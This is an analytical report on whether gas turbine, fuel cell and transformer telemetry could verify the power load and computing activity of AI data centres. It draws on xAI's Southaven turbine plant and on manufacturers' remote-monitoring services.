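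The heat rate in this check has to come from a source other than the suspect readings, such as an earlier test of the same turbine. If the investigator calculates it from those readings, the output and the fuel will always agree. Published ratings are a rough substitute, because wear and part-load running both raise the heat rate. GE Energy's *Gas Turbines*, an old catalogue, lists 8,770 kJ/kWh for the LM6000, an aeroderivative turbine of about 43 MW. The investigator also needs to know whether a steam turbine drives the same generator, as in some combined-cycle plants, because the normal efficiency can then exceed 60%.

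American regulators already accept a simple version of this check. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Pt. 75, App. D* (2014), part of its rules on power plant emissions, lets a plant use it between full tests of its fuel meter. After a successful meter test, the plant collects at least 168 hours of data to set a baseline for how much fuel it burns per megawatt. Every quarter it calculates the same ratio for each hour and averages the percentage differences from the baseline. It passes if the average difference is at most 10%, or 15% for plants with an average load of 50 MW or less.

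The test is meant to find faulty meters and would be rather loose as a check for cheating. The operator of a plant that averaged 297 MW could misstate its output by nearly 30 MW and still pass, and 30 MW is enough for a fair-sized AI data centre. A verifier could do better by comparing each reading with the heat rate expected at that load, instead of using one ratio for all of them.

Under the same rule, a gas company's billing meter can be exempt from the usual accuracy tests only if the gas company and the plant have no owner in common. The same reasoning would apply to a data centre, because the turbine's owner wouldn't control an independent gas company's bills, which record fuel use.

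### When several readings are false

Ashraf and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict a turbine's power output from nine other measurements, including the fuel flow, the exhaust temperature, the weather, and the pressure and temperature of the air leaving the compressor. On data not used in training, its typical error was 1.2 MW. The compressor readings mattered most, so an owner who falsified only the output and the fuel flow would probably make them inconsistent with the other readings.

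Testing the readings together is important. Ashraf and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the most efficient way to produce 390 MW, constraining each input only to its normal range. The program chose the lowest fuel flow on record, 28.6 pounds a second. That fuel flow and the 390 MW output are each normal, but together they would mean an efficiency of about 71%, which no gas turbine can reach.

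The program gave a sensible answer, 47.4 pounds a second, once the researchers limited the Mahalanobis distance of the solution from the plant's past data. This distance measures how unusual a whole set of readings is:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the set of readings, μ is the set of their past averages, and Σ is a matrix of how much each reading varies and how much each pair varies together. Because fuel flow and compressor pressure normally rise together, a high value of one with a low value of the other gives a large distance, even if neither value is extreme. A verifier could apply the same measure to a turbine's telemetry if it had a period of past data that it trusted.

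GE has tested a detector of this general kind, called Digital Ghost, on a full-size machine. GE Research reported 99% accuracy in simulations and laboratory tests. Slides from GE describe a later trial on a 9HA.02 turbine at the company's test stand in Greenville, South Carolina. The team added false offsets to the signals of three critical sensors while the turbine ran, and Digital Ghost detected, located and neutralised the attacks.

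But the test simulated an attacker who could reach only a few sensors. The owner of a data centre controls the whole site and could alter every reading consistently, or send a recording of last month's data, unless the equipment authenticates what it sends. An investigator might still detect a recording by comparing its air temperature readings at the compressor inlet with local weather records.

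### The owner controls the connection

GE Vernova receives telemetry only from owners who agree to send it. It tells owners of aeroderivative turbines who see no data in the customer portal to ask about buying the services that supply it. GE Vernova's *APM Performance Intelligence* (2023) lists a network connection at the plant and an on-site monitor or similar device as requirements for cloud software that tracks heat rate. The monitor is on the owner's property, and the owner could stop the readings by unplugging either the device or the network connection.

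An owner who disconnected from the monitoring centre would lose early warning of faults and quick advice after a trip, and might breach the service agreement if it required monitoring. An owner with something to hide might accept that for a while, but probably not for years.

GE Vernova can tell a stopped turbine from a disconnected one because it still receives data from turbines on standby, though somewhat less than from those that are generating. Data showing no speed and no output are good evidence that a connected turbine is off. A verifier should not draw the same conclusion from missing data, because the turbine could be running at full load with the cable unplugged. The verifier would also need to know that the centre had been expecting data from that turbine.

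The lockbox is the device that GE documents mention most often in connection with cutting off access. It is a switch for the router that lets GE's engineers reach the plant's control screens from outside, for instance to adjust combustion. GE Power's *Cyber Security Related Supplemental Information for Monitoring & Diagnostics (M&D) Products* (2021) recommends keeping it locked off unless such work is under way. GE Vernova (2023) states that the customer fully owns and manages it. Turning the lockbox off shuts the engineers out of the controls, but it doesn't necessarily stop the plant from sending readings to Atlanta.

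Many plants go further and install a data diode, hardware that lets data out but nothing in. Myers said this kind of separation was becoming the norm. *Waterfall for GE OSM* (2023), a Waterfall Security sales sheet, describes a diode that copies data from GE's on-site monitor to a second server outside the control network in real time. GE's engineers consult that copy.

An investigator therefore loses little routine data because of a diode. Requesting something extra from the controller is harder, because it requires additional hardware. The second server is also one more place where the owner could alter the readings before they leave the site.

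Sending data in batches or over slow connections matters more to a verifier who wants immediate warning than to one who checks totals. If a plant sent its output readings once a day, the verifier could still calculate the month's energy, but might learn of a sudden jump in load a day late.

GE Vernova says it may store and process information outside the United States, and that customers can ask for contractual limits on where the data are held and which staff have access. The location could determine which government can demand the readings. These limits are separate from the contractual limits on naming a plant's owner.

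### Mitsubishi Power and Siemens Energy

Other large manufacturers have similar arrangements. Mitsubishi's monitoring centre in Orlando, Florida, receives all data points from each unit every one to three seconds and keeps the data for at least two years, according to Control Global's *Gas Turbine Remote Monitoring*. A verifier who asked about a turbine's load three years earlier might therefore find that the detailed record was gone.

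Mitsubishi also offers monitoring for smaller turbines of the kind that many data centre developers are buying. Mitsubishi Power Aero's *Remote Monitoring and Diagnostic Reporting for FT8® and FT4000® Gas Turbine Packages* specifies one reading a second in normal operation and 100 a second around a trip. As at GE Vernova, a computer at the plant collects the data. Customers can choose to have engineers review it immediately or to get a report every month or quarter.

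Siemens Energy's monitoring also starts from the plant's control system. An engineer named Robson told Power Magazine that the best candidates for remote monitoring were plants with a modern control system, such as Siemens Energy's Omnivise T3000, and a good digital connection. Such plants can send data in real time and let engineers diagnose problems remotely. A new data centre plant would usually meet both conditions, but one with an old, second-hand turbine might not.

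The company that receives a turbine's telemetry isn't always its manufacturer. GE Vernova's centre monitors some turbines made by Siemens and other manufacturers, and PSM, an independent service firm, runs its own round-the-clock centre in Jupiter, Florida. An investigator would have to ask the owner or find the monitoring contract to learn who receives the data.

### Where the telemetry ends

Myers said the centre's work covered the power plant "within the fence". Its data can cover the fuel entering the turbine and the electricity leaving the generator, but generally nothing beyond that. In 2018 the centre monitored thermal power plants and battery storage, and Justin Eggart, a senior GE engineer, said a similar centre might monitor transformers and power lines in the future.

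Suppose the 297 MW turbine stands beside an AI data centre that also has a grid connection. The data centre might use all 297 MW, use 200 MW while the owner sells the other 97 MW, or use 350 MW and buy the difference from the grid. The generator's output would be the same in all three cases. If the plant also had a steam turbine with its own generator, an investigator would have to add that generator's output before comparing the plant with the data centre.

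The pattern of output over time is only weak evidence of a data centre. Steady output day and night would be consistent with one, but aluminium smelters and many power stations that sell to the grid also run day and night. To find out how much of the electricity reached the servers, the investigator would need a meter on the data centre's own supply.

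## AI data centres that run on their own gas turbines

When a data centre has no grid connection, nearly all the electricity from its turbines goes to the site, so their output is close to the site's load. The best-documented plant of this kind is in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, generates power for the Colossus 2 data centre. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and the company now also goes by SpaceXAI and SpaceXSI.

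Colossus 2 is just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, the grid couldn't supply enough electricity on xAI's timetable, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers. Mississippi let xAI run them for up to a year without air permits because they were mobile. Residents and civil rights groups sued, and the dispute revealed far more about the plant than most data centre developers would release.

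### Sixty-nine turbines on trailers

On 30 July 2026, Mississippi's environmental regulator and MZX Tech, which operates the plant, agreed on dates for shutting down the turbines. The NAACP (2026), the civil rights organisation behind one of the lawsuits, describes MZX as a wholly owned subsidiary of xAI. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) lists 69 turbines: 34 GE Vernova TM2500s, 21 Mitsubishi FT8s and 14 Titan 130s made by Solar Turbines.

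The inventory gives each turbine's capacity, its expected output in mild local weather and the day it arrived. Adding up the expected outputs by date shows how fast the plant grew:

| Date | Turbines on site | Combined expected output |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August 2025 | 18 | 364 MW |
| 6 January 2026 | 27 | 505 MW |
| 10 June 2026 | 60 | 1,432 MW |
| 15 July 2026 | 69 | 1,702 MW |

These totals are upper limits on what the turbines could supply, but they can still be used to check some claims. On 17 January 2026 Elon Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational and the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world", a claim that Earthjustice, an environmental law group, quoted in a notice of its intent to sue. The 27 turbines then at Southaven could deliver about half a gigawatt. Cold January air would have raised their output somewhat, but their combined rated capacity was only 576 MW. So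 either Colossus 2 had a large supply from somewhere else, or it was drawing far less than a gigawatt. The turbines' combined expected output didn't pass 1,000 MW until 1 May.

A count of turbines goes out of date quickly. In January, xAI acknowledged having 27, which matches the inventory for that month. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, compared that figure with the 59 reported in emails between regulators and xAI's representatives. The count of 59 was already too low when the article appeared on 14 July, because eight more turbines had arrived.

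The state had no system for tracking turbines as xAI added them. Rozier (2026) reported in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* that the company added turbines without telling the regulator beforehand, and that the regulator said in May that xAI didn't have to. The order now bars any more mobile turbines at the site.

### Evidence that the turbines run

People living near the Southaven plant can hear it running, and Gaffney describes a constant drone that goes through the walls of their homes. The order refers to MZX as operating all 69 turbines, and the company's own statement, SpaceXSI's *Greater Memphis Area Site Updates* (2026), describes them as currently powering its facility. This is good evidence that the plant runs, but not that all 69 turbines run at once. A plant without a grid connection needs spare turbines in case one trips.

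Aerial photographs can show how many turbines a site has, and thermal images can show which of them are hot. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recounts that a flight over Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data centre, found 35 turbines in spring 2025. xAI had applied for a permit for 15 of them. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which had the site photographed, also released thermal images that showed more than 30 turbines operating, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. But a thermal image covers only a moment, and it may not show how much power a turbine is producing, because exhaust at part load can be nearly as hot as at full load.

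Mississippi's order requires a few ongoing records. Every two weeks MZX must report which turbines it has deactivated. It must also test the emissions of the 14 Titan 130s, then monitor their temperature and pressure continuously and send the state the data every two weeks. The readings should show when those turbines ran. But the Titan 130s account for only about 11% of the plant's expected output, and the order doesn't require figures for fuel or megawatts. The state might also get only three months of data, because MZX had until late September to begin testing and the Titan 130s have to stop by 31 December 2026.

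The public record for late 2026 is therefore mostly a schedule for shutting turbines down. Eleven turbines had to stop by the end of August. If they did, 58 remained in early December, with an expected output of about 1,430 MW. Another 16 must stop by the end of the year, which would leave 42 turbines and about 1,200 MW. SpaceXSI has promised to remove the last of them by July 2027.

A permanent plant is replacing the mobile turbines. According to Desoto County News, it will have 41 turbines and a capacity of about 1.2 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported that xAI was already using eight of the permitted units by 3 November. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reported that the state's permit board upheld the permit for all 41 after a hearing on 9 and 10 November. Permits of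 this kind usually require records of fuel use and emissions, so the permanent turbines should be easier to track than the mobile ones.

None of this shows the plant's load on any particular day. An investigator would need output readings from the company or a supplier to determine it.

### Who could supply the readings

GE Vernova's 34 turbines account for about 52% of the mobile plant's expected output, Mitsubishi's for 37% and Solar's for 11%. Even if every TM2500 sent telemetry to Atlanta and GE Vernova shared all of it, a verifier could track only about half the plant's output. To measure the total, the verifier would need all three manufacturers to cooperate, and xAI would need to have bought monitoring from each.

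The permanent plant will be simpler in this respect. Solar Turbines makes 33 of the 41 units. The other eight are aircraft engines converted by ProEnergy, so the verifier would have to ask ProEnergy about those, not the engines' original manufacturer.

It is harder to tell who owns and maintains the mobile turbines, because the state's inventory lists neither. 512 Pixels' *xAI May Turn to North Mississippi for Powering Second Memphis Site* described a partnership between xAI and Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a turbine rental company, to supply up to 900 MW to the second Memphis data centre. According to MarketBeat, Solaris still described that venture as under development in April 2026. Musk has also paid about $1 billion for a company that owns and operates a large fleet of mobile turbines. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the congressional committee that oversees energy, raised that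 purchase in a letter to Musk and asked for a list of every turbine that had powered either data centre.

Some turbines at Southaven may therefore belong to xAI or its affiliates and others to a lessor. Solaris has bought a repair and maintenance firm (The Energy Mag, *Solaris Energy Infrastructure Reports $219 Million Revenue for Q2 2026*), so it can do at least some of the work on its turbines without the manufacturer. xAI's control room is the only place that must have readings from every turbine, because someone has to balance the plant's output against the data centre's demand from second to second.

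### From megawatts to chips

Suppose that a verifier does obtain the readings. The site's load at any moment is:

site load = generator output − plant's own use − exports − battery charging + battery discharge + grid imports

A fully off-grid site has no grid imports or exports. The plant's own use includes gas compressors, pumps and, for most of the Southaven turbines, equipment that purifies the water fed into the burners to reduce pollution. For example, if five TM2500s deliver 28 MW each, they supply 140 MW in total. If the plant uses 3 MW and its batteries are charging at 7 MW, 130 MW is left for the data centre.

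Some of that power runs the cooling, and some is lost in the electrical equipment. Engineers express this overhead as the ratio of the site's total power to the power that reaches the servers. At a ratio of 1.2, the servers get 130 ÷ 1.2 = 108 MW. Each H100, with its share of the server's other parts and the network, needs about 1.3 kW, so 108 MW is enough for about 83,000 H100s at full power.

The ratio adds a moderate error. At 1.1, which is good for a large data centre, the answer would be 91,000 H100s, and at 1.4 it would be 71,000. Uncertainty about the type of chip matters more. The GB200, a newer Nvidia chip, comes in racks of 72 that draw about 120 kW, or 1.7 kW per chip, and its successor, the GB300, needs about 1.9 kW. Here is what 108 MW could power, with computing capacity in H100-equivalents (one is the capacity of a single H100, here for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training):

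| Chip | Power per chip, with its share of the server | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.8 kW | 135,000 | 43,000 |
| H100 | 1.3 kW | 83,000 | 83,000 |
| GB200 | 1.7 kW | 64,000 | 160,000 |
| GB300 | 1.9 kW | 57,000 | 140,000 |

If the chips are newer, the same load supports fewer of them but usually more computing. For a verifier who knew only that the site drew 130 MW, the highest estimate of its computing capacity would be nearly four times the lowest, and allowing for the newest chips would widen that range. If an agreement limited each site to 100,000 H100-equivalents, the verifier could not tell from the load alone whether this site complied.

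The table is also based on every chip working at full power. If the chips averaged 70% of their maximum, 119,000 H100s would produce the same load as 83,000 at full power. The result is therefore a better measure of how much computing is under way than of how many chips are in the building.

Robonomics' *SpaceX*, an analyst's newsletter about the company's stock market filing, says the chips at Colossus 2 are mainly GB200s and GB300s. That allows a rough check of the figures in Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, which gave about 770,000 chips and 1 GW of computing load for xAI's three buildings in early 2026, or 1.3 kW per chip. This would be right if all the chips were H100s. But Robonomics assumes about 230,000 chips at Colossus 1, mostly H100s and the similar H200s. If the other 540,000 were GB200s or GB300s, the total load would be 1.2 to 1.3 GW at full power. Either the chip count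 is too high, the load figure is too low, or many of the chips were idle or not yet installed.

Cooling equipment visible in satellite images provides another check. FAS reports that Epoch AI, a research group, used the chillers and cooling towers at Colossus 1 to estimate that the site could use 200 to 500 MW. The published figure was 300 MW. The range is too wide to expose a small lie, but a site with 1,700 MW of turbines and cooling for only 300 MW would need an explanation.

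Changes in load are easier to interpret than the load itself. If a site's chips stay the same and its load falls from 130 MW to 50 MW, most of the computing has probably stopped, whatever type they are. So turbine data would suit an agreement to pause work at declared sites better than one that capped their computing capacity. The verifier would need readings from before the pause, and some load would remain during it because idle servers and their cooling still draw power.

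All of this is less certain when one plant feeds several buildings. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*, reported in early November that Musk had announced two more data centres in Southaven. If they share the plant, its output will show their combined load, and an investigator will not be able to tell from the turbines whether one building's load has fallen while another's has risen.

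### Training, serving and batteries

The pattern of the load may show whether the chips are training a model or serving users. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, wait while they exchange results, then calculate again. Power can drop steeply at each exchange, sometimes more than once a second, and it drops for longer when the run saves its progress or a fault stops it. Users' requests arrive at different times, so their effects on the load average out. The load of a system that serves users therefore tends to rise and fall over the day with the number of people using it.

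Training a model and serving users are less distinct than they used to be. In much current training, a model writes long answers to practice problems and then learns from the ones that succeed. While it writes, the chips do the same work as when they serve users. A site may also do both at once.

Swings of this kind strain turbines because each one heats and cools the metal, and when the load drops suddenly, the turbine has to cut its fuel before it speeds up too much. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, a summary of a CNBC documentary, reports that the load at Colossus was "blowing out" the gas turbines, after which xAI returned to the grid and kept gas units and batteries as backup. This second-hand account includes no readings, so it is weak evidence about the size or speed of the swings, but it suggests that they were large enough for whoever repaired the turbines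 to notice.

Satellite images from October 2025 show 12 turbines at Colossus 1, according to FAS, and the local utility had arranged 300 MW of grid power. If the turbines were only backup, they could sit unused for weeks while the data centre trained models at full power, and investigators could wrongly conclude that it was not running.

xAI now uses batteries on a very large scale. In 2026 SpaceX deployed the first gigawatt-scale installation of Tesla's Megapack batteries, paired with gas turbines, according to Eka VC's *50 interesting things for climate & health in the SpaceX S-1*, which draws on the company's stock market filing. Electrek notes that the electricity they store comes overwhelmingly from natural gas.

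Batteries like these can keep the fast swings from reaching the turbines at all. Suppose the data centre alternates between 140 MW and 80 MW every few seconds, spending equal time at each. The battery supplies 30 MW during the high phase and absorbs 30 MW during the low one, so the turbines run steadily at 110 MW, plus a little to cover losses. Operators can also smooth the load without a battery by having the chips run unneeded calculations when they would otherwise be idle. Even without smoothing, an investigator with one reading a minute would miss swings this fast, because several would occur between readings.

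A big enough battery can also hide the daily cycle in a service's power demand. If demand is 30 MW above average for twelve hours and 30 MW below it for the next twelve, the battery has to store 360 megawatt-hours. A gigawatt-scale battery that can run at full power for two hours holds about 2,000 megawatt-hours, enough to flatten a daily swing of more than 160 MW above and below average.

But a battery only shifts energy from one time to another and loses some on the way, so over a week the turbines must still generate everything the data centre used. The weekly total is therefore the better figure for a verifier who wants to know how much computing took place, rather than what kind.

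To study the pattern, the investigator would have to measure power on the servers' side of the battery, and even that might not be enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would be difficult to tell what chips are doing from external measurements such as power consumption if a government were trying to cheat. They thought it might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record what known training runs look like in those measurements. A turbine's output is a much cruder measure than the power of individual chips because it combines the power use of the whole site.

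A steady load at a data centre's own power plant rules out some explanations. Without a grid connection, the owner can't be selling the power to the grid, and the site has no other large industrial user, such as an aluminium smelter. The load could still come from scientific computing or from cryptocurrency mining, which also keeps chips at full power day and night. It might not come from computers at all. Builders test new data centres with load banks, which are large electric heaters that imitate servers, and a developer who wanted to appear busy could leave them on. This would be expensive, and the developer would have to remove the heat, but the turbines would run exactly as they do for real work.

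At Southaven, the evidence that the load is AI comes from statements by xAI and the US Department of Justice. xAI describes Colossus 2 as a computer for Grok. Pallone recounts that in June 2026 the department asked the court to dismiss the NAACP's lawsuit, arguing that an attempt to cut off the power supporting Grok threatened national security. The department had a motive to exaggerate Grok's importance, but little reason to invent what the electricity was for. Neither statement establishes whose AI models are running. Robonomics describes a deal under which Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month to use 110,000 chips, and the turbines' output would look the same whichever company's models were running.

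### Mobile turbines and packagers

A mobile turbine may leave a site before it needs the service that would give evidence of its use. At Southaven, most of the turbines may stay no more than twelve months. A turbine running continuously for a year would log 8,760 hours, about a third of the usual 24,000-hour interval between hot-section inspections. The engineers who eventually open it could confirm heavy use, but it might by then be at another site, such as an oilfield in Texas, and the wear on its parts wouldn't show how many of the hours were run for Colossus 2.

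A verifier could try to follow each turbine from site to site by its serial number. The Mississippi inventory labels the turbines 1 to 69 but doesn't give their serial numbers, so nobody could match its entries to a manufacturer's records without asking xAI. Pallone asked xAI whether it would move its turbines to another site after twelve months. The answer matters for tracking AI as well as for air pollution.

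The manufacturer's tie can be weak from the start if it sells through a packager, a company that buys turbines and builds them into complete generating units. In July 2026 Baker Hughes and Dynamis Power Solutions announced that Dynamis had ordered 76 turbines totalling about 1.3 GW, or about 17 MW each. According to Power Online's *Dynamis Power Solutions Awards Baker Hughes Major Power Generation Order*, Baker Hughes supplies the turbines, gearboxes, generators and control systems, and Dynamis builds them into "hypermobile" units for data centres and the oil and gas industry.

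The order is good evidence that 76 turbines will be built, but very weak evidence about AI, because the announcement names no sites and doesn't give the share that will go to data centres. It also mentions no service agreement or remote monitoring. Baker Hughes may well provide both, since it supplies the control systems that would produce the telemetry, but it would have to arrange this with Dynamis or whoever ends up owning the turbines.

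Baker Hughes has a 13-year contract to service machines at a known plant for a known customer at Bonny Island in Nigeria. For a Dynamis unit, the same information could be spread over several companies. Baker Hughes would know which turbine it sold, Dynamis would know who bought the finished unit, and the buyer would know where it was and how hard it ran. If the buyer rented the unit out, the site's operator might be a fourth company. A verifier who started from Baker Hughes's sales list would need answers from all of them, and could lose track of a unit that was resold privately.

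Leasing doesn't always weaken the evidence, however. Solaris has bought turbines of the same Baker Hughes model, according to Quartr's *Solaris Energy Infrastructure (SEI) Q1 2026 earnings summary*. MarketBeat reported that Solaris has more than 2 GW under contract with three technology companies, for terms of up to 10 to 15 years. These contracts can last as long as many manufacturers' service agreements. A lessor has to know where its turbines are, and if it also maintains them, it needs to know how much they run. For a data centre that rents its power plant, the lessor may therefore be a better source than the manufacturer.

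When a developer buys its turbines outright, there is no leasing company to ask about their use. xAI seems to be moving towards ownership, since The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing reveals Musk’s clean energy contradiction* reported plans to buy another $2.8 billion worth of turbines. If a company owns the turbines, employs the people who run them and owns a firm that maintains mobile fleets, almost all the evidence about load could stay inside one corporate group.

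### Fuel cells at Equinix

Some data centres generate their own power with fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. The American manufacturer Bloom Energy has supplied fuel cells for a decade to Equinix, which rents out data centre space, and their total capacity has passed 100 MW, according to POWER Magazine's *Bloom Energy and Equinix* (2026).

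Bloom generally maintains the fuel cells it sells and monitors them from its own control centres, so it probably has output readings from most of the Equinix units, although its role may differ from site to site. The cells gradually lose performance, and after several years the owner has to buy replacements from Bloom because other companies' cells don't fit. There is usually no packager between Bloom and the owner, and the units stay where Bloom installed them.

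A verifier might get better load data from Bloom about Equinix than from any single manufacturer about Southaven, but the data would be much less useful for finding AI. Equinix's buildings usually have grid power too, so Bloom's readings would cover only part of the load. The buildings also contain many customers' servers, so the electricity might be running a bank's payment system or a video service.

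## AI data centres on the grid: what transformer makers can see

Most AI data centres buy their electricity from the grid, so an investigator has no turbine manufacturer to ask about them. The combined load on the large transformers at a site's substation equals the power the site draws from the grid. But the transformer manufacturer rarely has the load figures, because a transformer's owner has little reason to keep in touch after delivery.

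### Decades with little maintenance

A transformer manufacturer has much less to gain from a long service contract than a turbine manufacturer does. The only moving part inside a transformer is the tap changer, according to Siemens Energy's *Transformers digitalization* (2026). Skog and Klempner (2022), in *Southern California Edison's business case for transformer online monitoring*, put the typical failure rate of large transformers at about 0.5% a year. Southern California Edison, which has 285 large transformers, sent oil samples to a laboratory every year for more than three decades, and each test costs $700 to $1,000. By comparison, Latvenergo pays GE Vernova about €2.5 million a year per turbine for service at Riga.

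In dissolved-gas analysis, a laboratory tests a transformer's oil for gases. Overheated insulation or sparks in the oil cause the oil and paper to break down and release gases such as hydrogen, and the mixture indicates what kind of fault is developing. The method is a poor guide to load because a healthy transformer produces little gas whether it is lightly or heavily loaded.

Yearly samples catch slow faults but often miss fast ones, so in 2006 Edison began fitting its large transformers with monitors that analyse the oil continuously. Edison runs software from Delta X Research that receives the results and emails Edison's own engineers if gas levels are high. The manufacturer isn't part of this arrangement, but it might hear about a fault if Edison made a warranty claim, which is one of the uses Skog and Klempner expect for the data. Even then, it would learn only about gases, moisture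 and the condition of the insulated terminals, which are what the monitors measure.

Transformer manufacturers do sell ongoing services. Hitachi ABB Power Grids (2021), now Hitachi Energy, announced remote services that customers could combine with a long-term service agreement, though both are optional.

### TXpert and Sensformer

The TXpert Hub gathers readings from a transformer of any make. Hitachi Energy's *TXpert™ Hub* lists temperature, current, voltage, dissolved gases and tap changer condition among the signals the device can handle. The device can send them to the substation or to a cloud service. Hitachi Energy's engineers help customers who buy remote services interpret the data, but the 2021 announcement describes the monitoring connection as running to the customer's own control room.

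Hitachi Energy suggests that data centres use the hub with software called APM Edge. APM Edge runs on the owner's premises and works on its own, according to Hitachi Energy's *Enhance maintenance planning*. The company lists remote services for grid operators' substations and chemical plants, but not for data centres. A data centre using the hub and APM Edge could have a detailed record of its transformers' load that Hitachi Energy never saw.

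Siemens took a different approach with the Sensformer, a transformer with a built-in internet connection, which it launched in 2018. Siemens' *Transformers meet connectivity* promised that every one would report its oil level, the temperature of the oil at the top of the tank, the current in its low-voltage winding, and its GPS location. The location is good evidence that the transformer is where the paperwork places it, provided nobody has moved the device or faked the signal. The current is better still, because it gives the load almost directly. If the low-voltage side runs at 33 kV and carries 1,750 amps, the load is:

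√3 × 33 kV × 1,750 A = 100,000 kVA, or 100 MVA

Engineers rate transformers in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, the figure in megawatts is usually only slightly lower.

Siemens Energy's *The Internet of Energy* (2021) describes the cloud as a channel parallel to the operator's control system, so a copy of the readings leaves the site by default. The operator can look up the transformer's past load in the cloud. It is less clear whether Siemens Energy's staff routinely look at the readings too. The company hosts or arranges the platform, so it could probably read them unless a contract or encryption prevented it. By 2026, Siemens Energy was also offering local storage and access only through the owner's internal network, which an AI developer worried about secrecy would presumably choose.

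Few adoption figures are available. Siemens Energy's *Siemens delivers 500th Sensformer for Brazilian customer ISA CTEEP* reports an early milestone, but Germany's distribution grid alone has hundreds of thousands of transformers. When the Sensformer was launched, the head of Siemens' transformer business predicted that all transformers would be Sensformers in the near future, but adoption has been slower. Fraunhofer IPT's *Transformatoren am Limit*, a white paper from a German research institute, reports a 2025 survey of 56 German grid operators, backed by 14 interviews. Continuous or remote monitoring was still the exception, and most operators relied on site visits and oil tests at fixed intervals. Most of the operators surveyed were small, and the survey didn't cover data centres. The new transformers at an AI site are more likely to have sensors than the average German one, but their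 manufacturer doesn't necessarily receive the data.

The company that receives a transformer's monitoring data may not have built the transformer. ABB's *Digital monitoring solution ensures clean bill of health* describes a Finnish hospital that monitors its transformers with add-on sensors. These measure sound, vibration, temperature and magnetic field, and work on any make of transformer. According to *Development of transformer monitoring device using IoT technology for condition based maintenance* (2026), owners can install another low-cost device without modifying the transformer or planning an outage. A verifier with access to the site could therefore fit its own sensors without involving the manufacturer.

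### Working out load from oil temperature

If an investigator has temperatures but no current readings, the load is still recoverable to some extent. A transformer wastes a little power as heat in two ways. The core gives off a roughly constant amount whenever the transformer is switched on, and the windings give off an amount that grows with the square of the current. The loading guide of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets electrical standards, combines the two:

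oil temperature rise = rated rise × ((1 + R × K²) ÷ (1 + R))^x

The rise is the temperature of the oil at the top of the tank minus that of the surrounding air, once temperatures have settled. K is the load as a share of the transformer's rating, and R is the ratio of winding losses to core losses at full load. The exponent x reflects how the cooling changes as the oil gets hotter.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Power Transformers Part 7 Loading Guide for Oil-Immersed Power Transformers* (2009) reproduces the IEC's 2005 edition. For a large transformer whose oil circulates without pumps, the guide gives example values of 6 for the loss ratio R, 0.8 for the oil exponent x and 52 °C for the top-oil temperature rise at rated load. The IEC revised the thermal models in 2018, but *Data-Driven vs Traditional Approaches to Power Transformer's Top-Oil Temperature Estimation* (Tembo, Bragone and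 colleagues, 2025) cites the newer edition for the same relationship between load and top-oil temperature.

Suppose the oil is 30 °C warmer than the air. Solving for K gives:

- (30 ÷ 52)^(1/0.8) = 0.503
- 0.503 × 7 = 3.52
- K = √((3.52 − 1) ÷ 6) = 0.65

A 100 MVA transformer would then be carrying about 65 MVA. The same formula shows where temperature is useful:

| Load, as a share of rating | Oil temperature above the air |
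|---|---|
| 0% (switched on) | 11.0 °C |
| 10% | 11.5 °C |
| 40% | 18.8 °C |
| 65% | 30.1 °C |
| 80% | 38.7 °C |
| 100% | 52.0 °C |

The oil in a transformer that is switched on with nothing connected is still 11 °C warmer than the air, so warm oil alone doesn't prove that a data centre is using power. At 10% load the oil is only half a degree warmer than that, a difference an ordinary thermometer could easily miss. Load is much easier to judge from temperature in the upper half of its range.

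The load estimate depends heavily on the constants. A worked example elsewhere in the guide uses R = 8 and a rated rise of 45 °C, and with those values the same 30 °C rise would mean 74% load. The right values for a particular transformer come mostly from the manufacturer's tests before delivery, so the manufacturer's most useful contribution could be an old test report, even if it has had no contact with the transformer since.

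Tembo and colleagues, from the Swedish university KTH and Hitachi Energy's research arm, checked the formula against a working transformer. They used its current and oil temperature, recorded every five minutes for about six months, and air temperatures from the nearest weather station. The IEC method's oil temperature differed from the measured one by 5.5 °C on average. With an error of that size, a reading of about 30 °C could mean a load anywhere between 54% and 75%. A true load of 40% could be estimated as anything from 21% to 53%.

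Their best neural network, which predicted temperature from load, reduced the average error to 1.5 °C. If the method worked equally well for estimating load from temperature, it would narrow the first range to between 62% and 68%. But they trained the network on nearly 140 days of measurements from that transformer, so a verifier would need load data it already trusted for a similar period.

Some monitoring software can also build a longer record from oil temperature by estimating how fast the insulating paper is ageing. Under the guide's rule for ordinary paper, the ageing rate halves for every 6 °C drop at the hottest point of the winding. With the values above and air at 20 °C, that point is at 98 °C at full load and about 65 °C at 65% load, so a year at 65% load would age the paper about as much as eight days at full load. Unlike a turbine's factored hours, this record reflects part-load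 running, but the hottest hours dominate it and it gives only a rough idea of the total energy.

### Fans and slow oil

Fans may have caused part of the IEC method's error in the Swedish study. Tembo and colleagues had no record of when extra cooling switched on, so they assumed it never did. Many transformers have a higher rating with fans than without. *Special Report for SC A2 Power Transformers and Reactors* (Rolles, Quintanilla and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the engineering association CIGRE, mentions one rated at 24 MVA without fans and 30 MVA with them. Using the guide's example constants for both modes, oil 30 °C above the air temperature would mean a load of about 15.6 MVA with the fans off and 19.4 MVA with them on.

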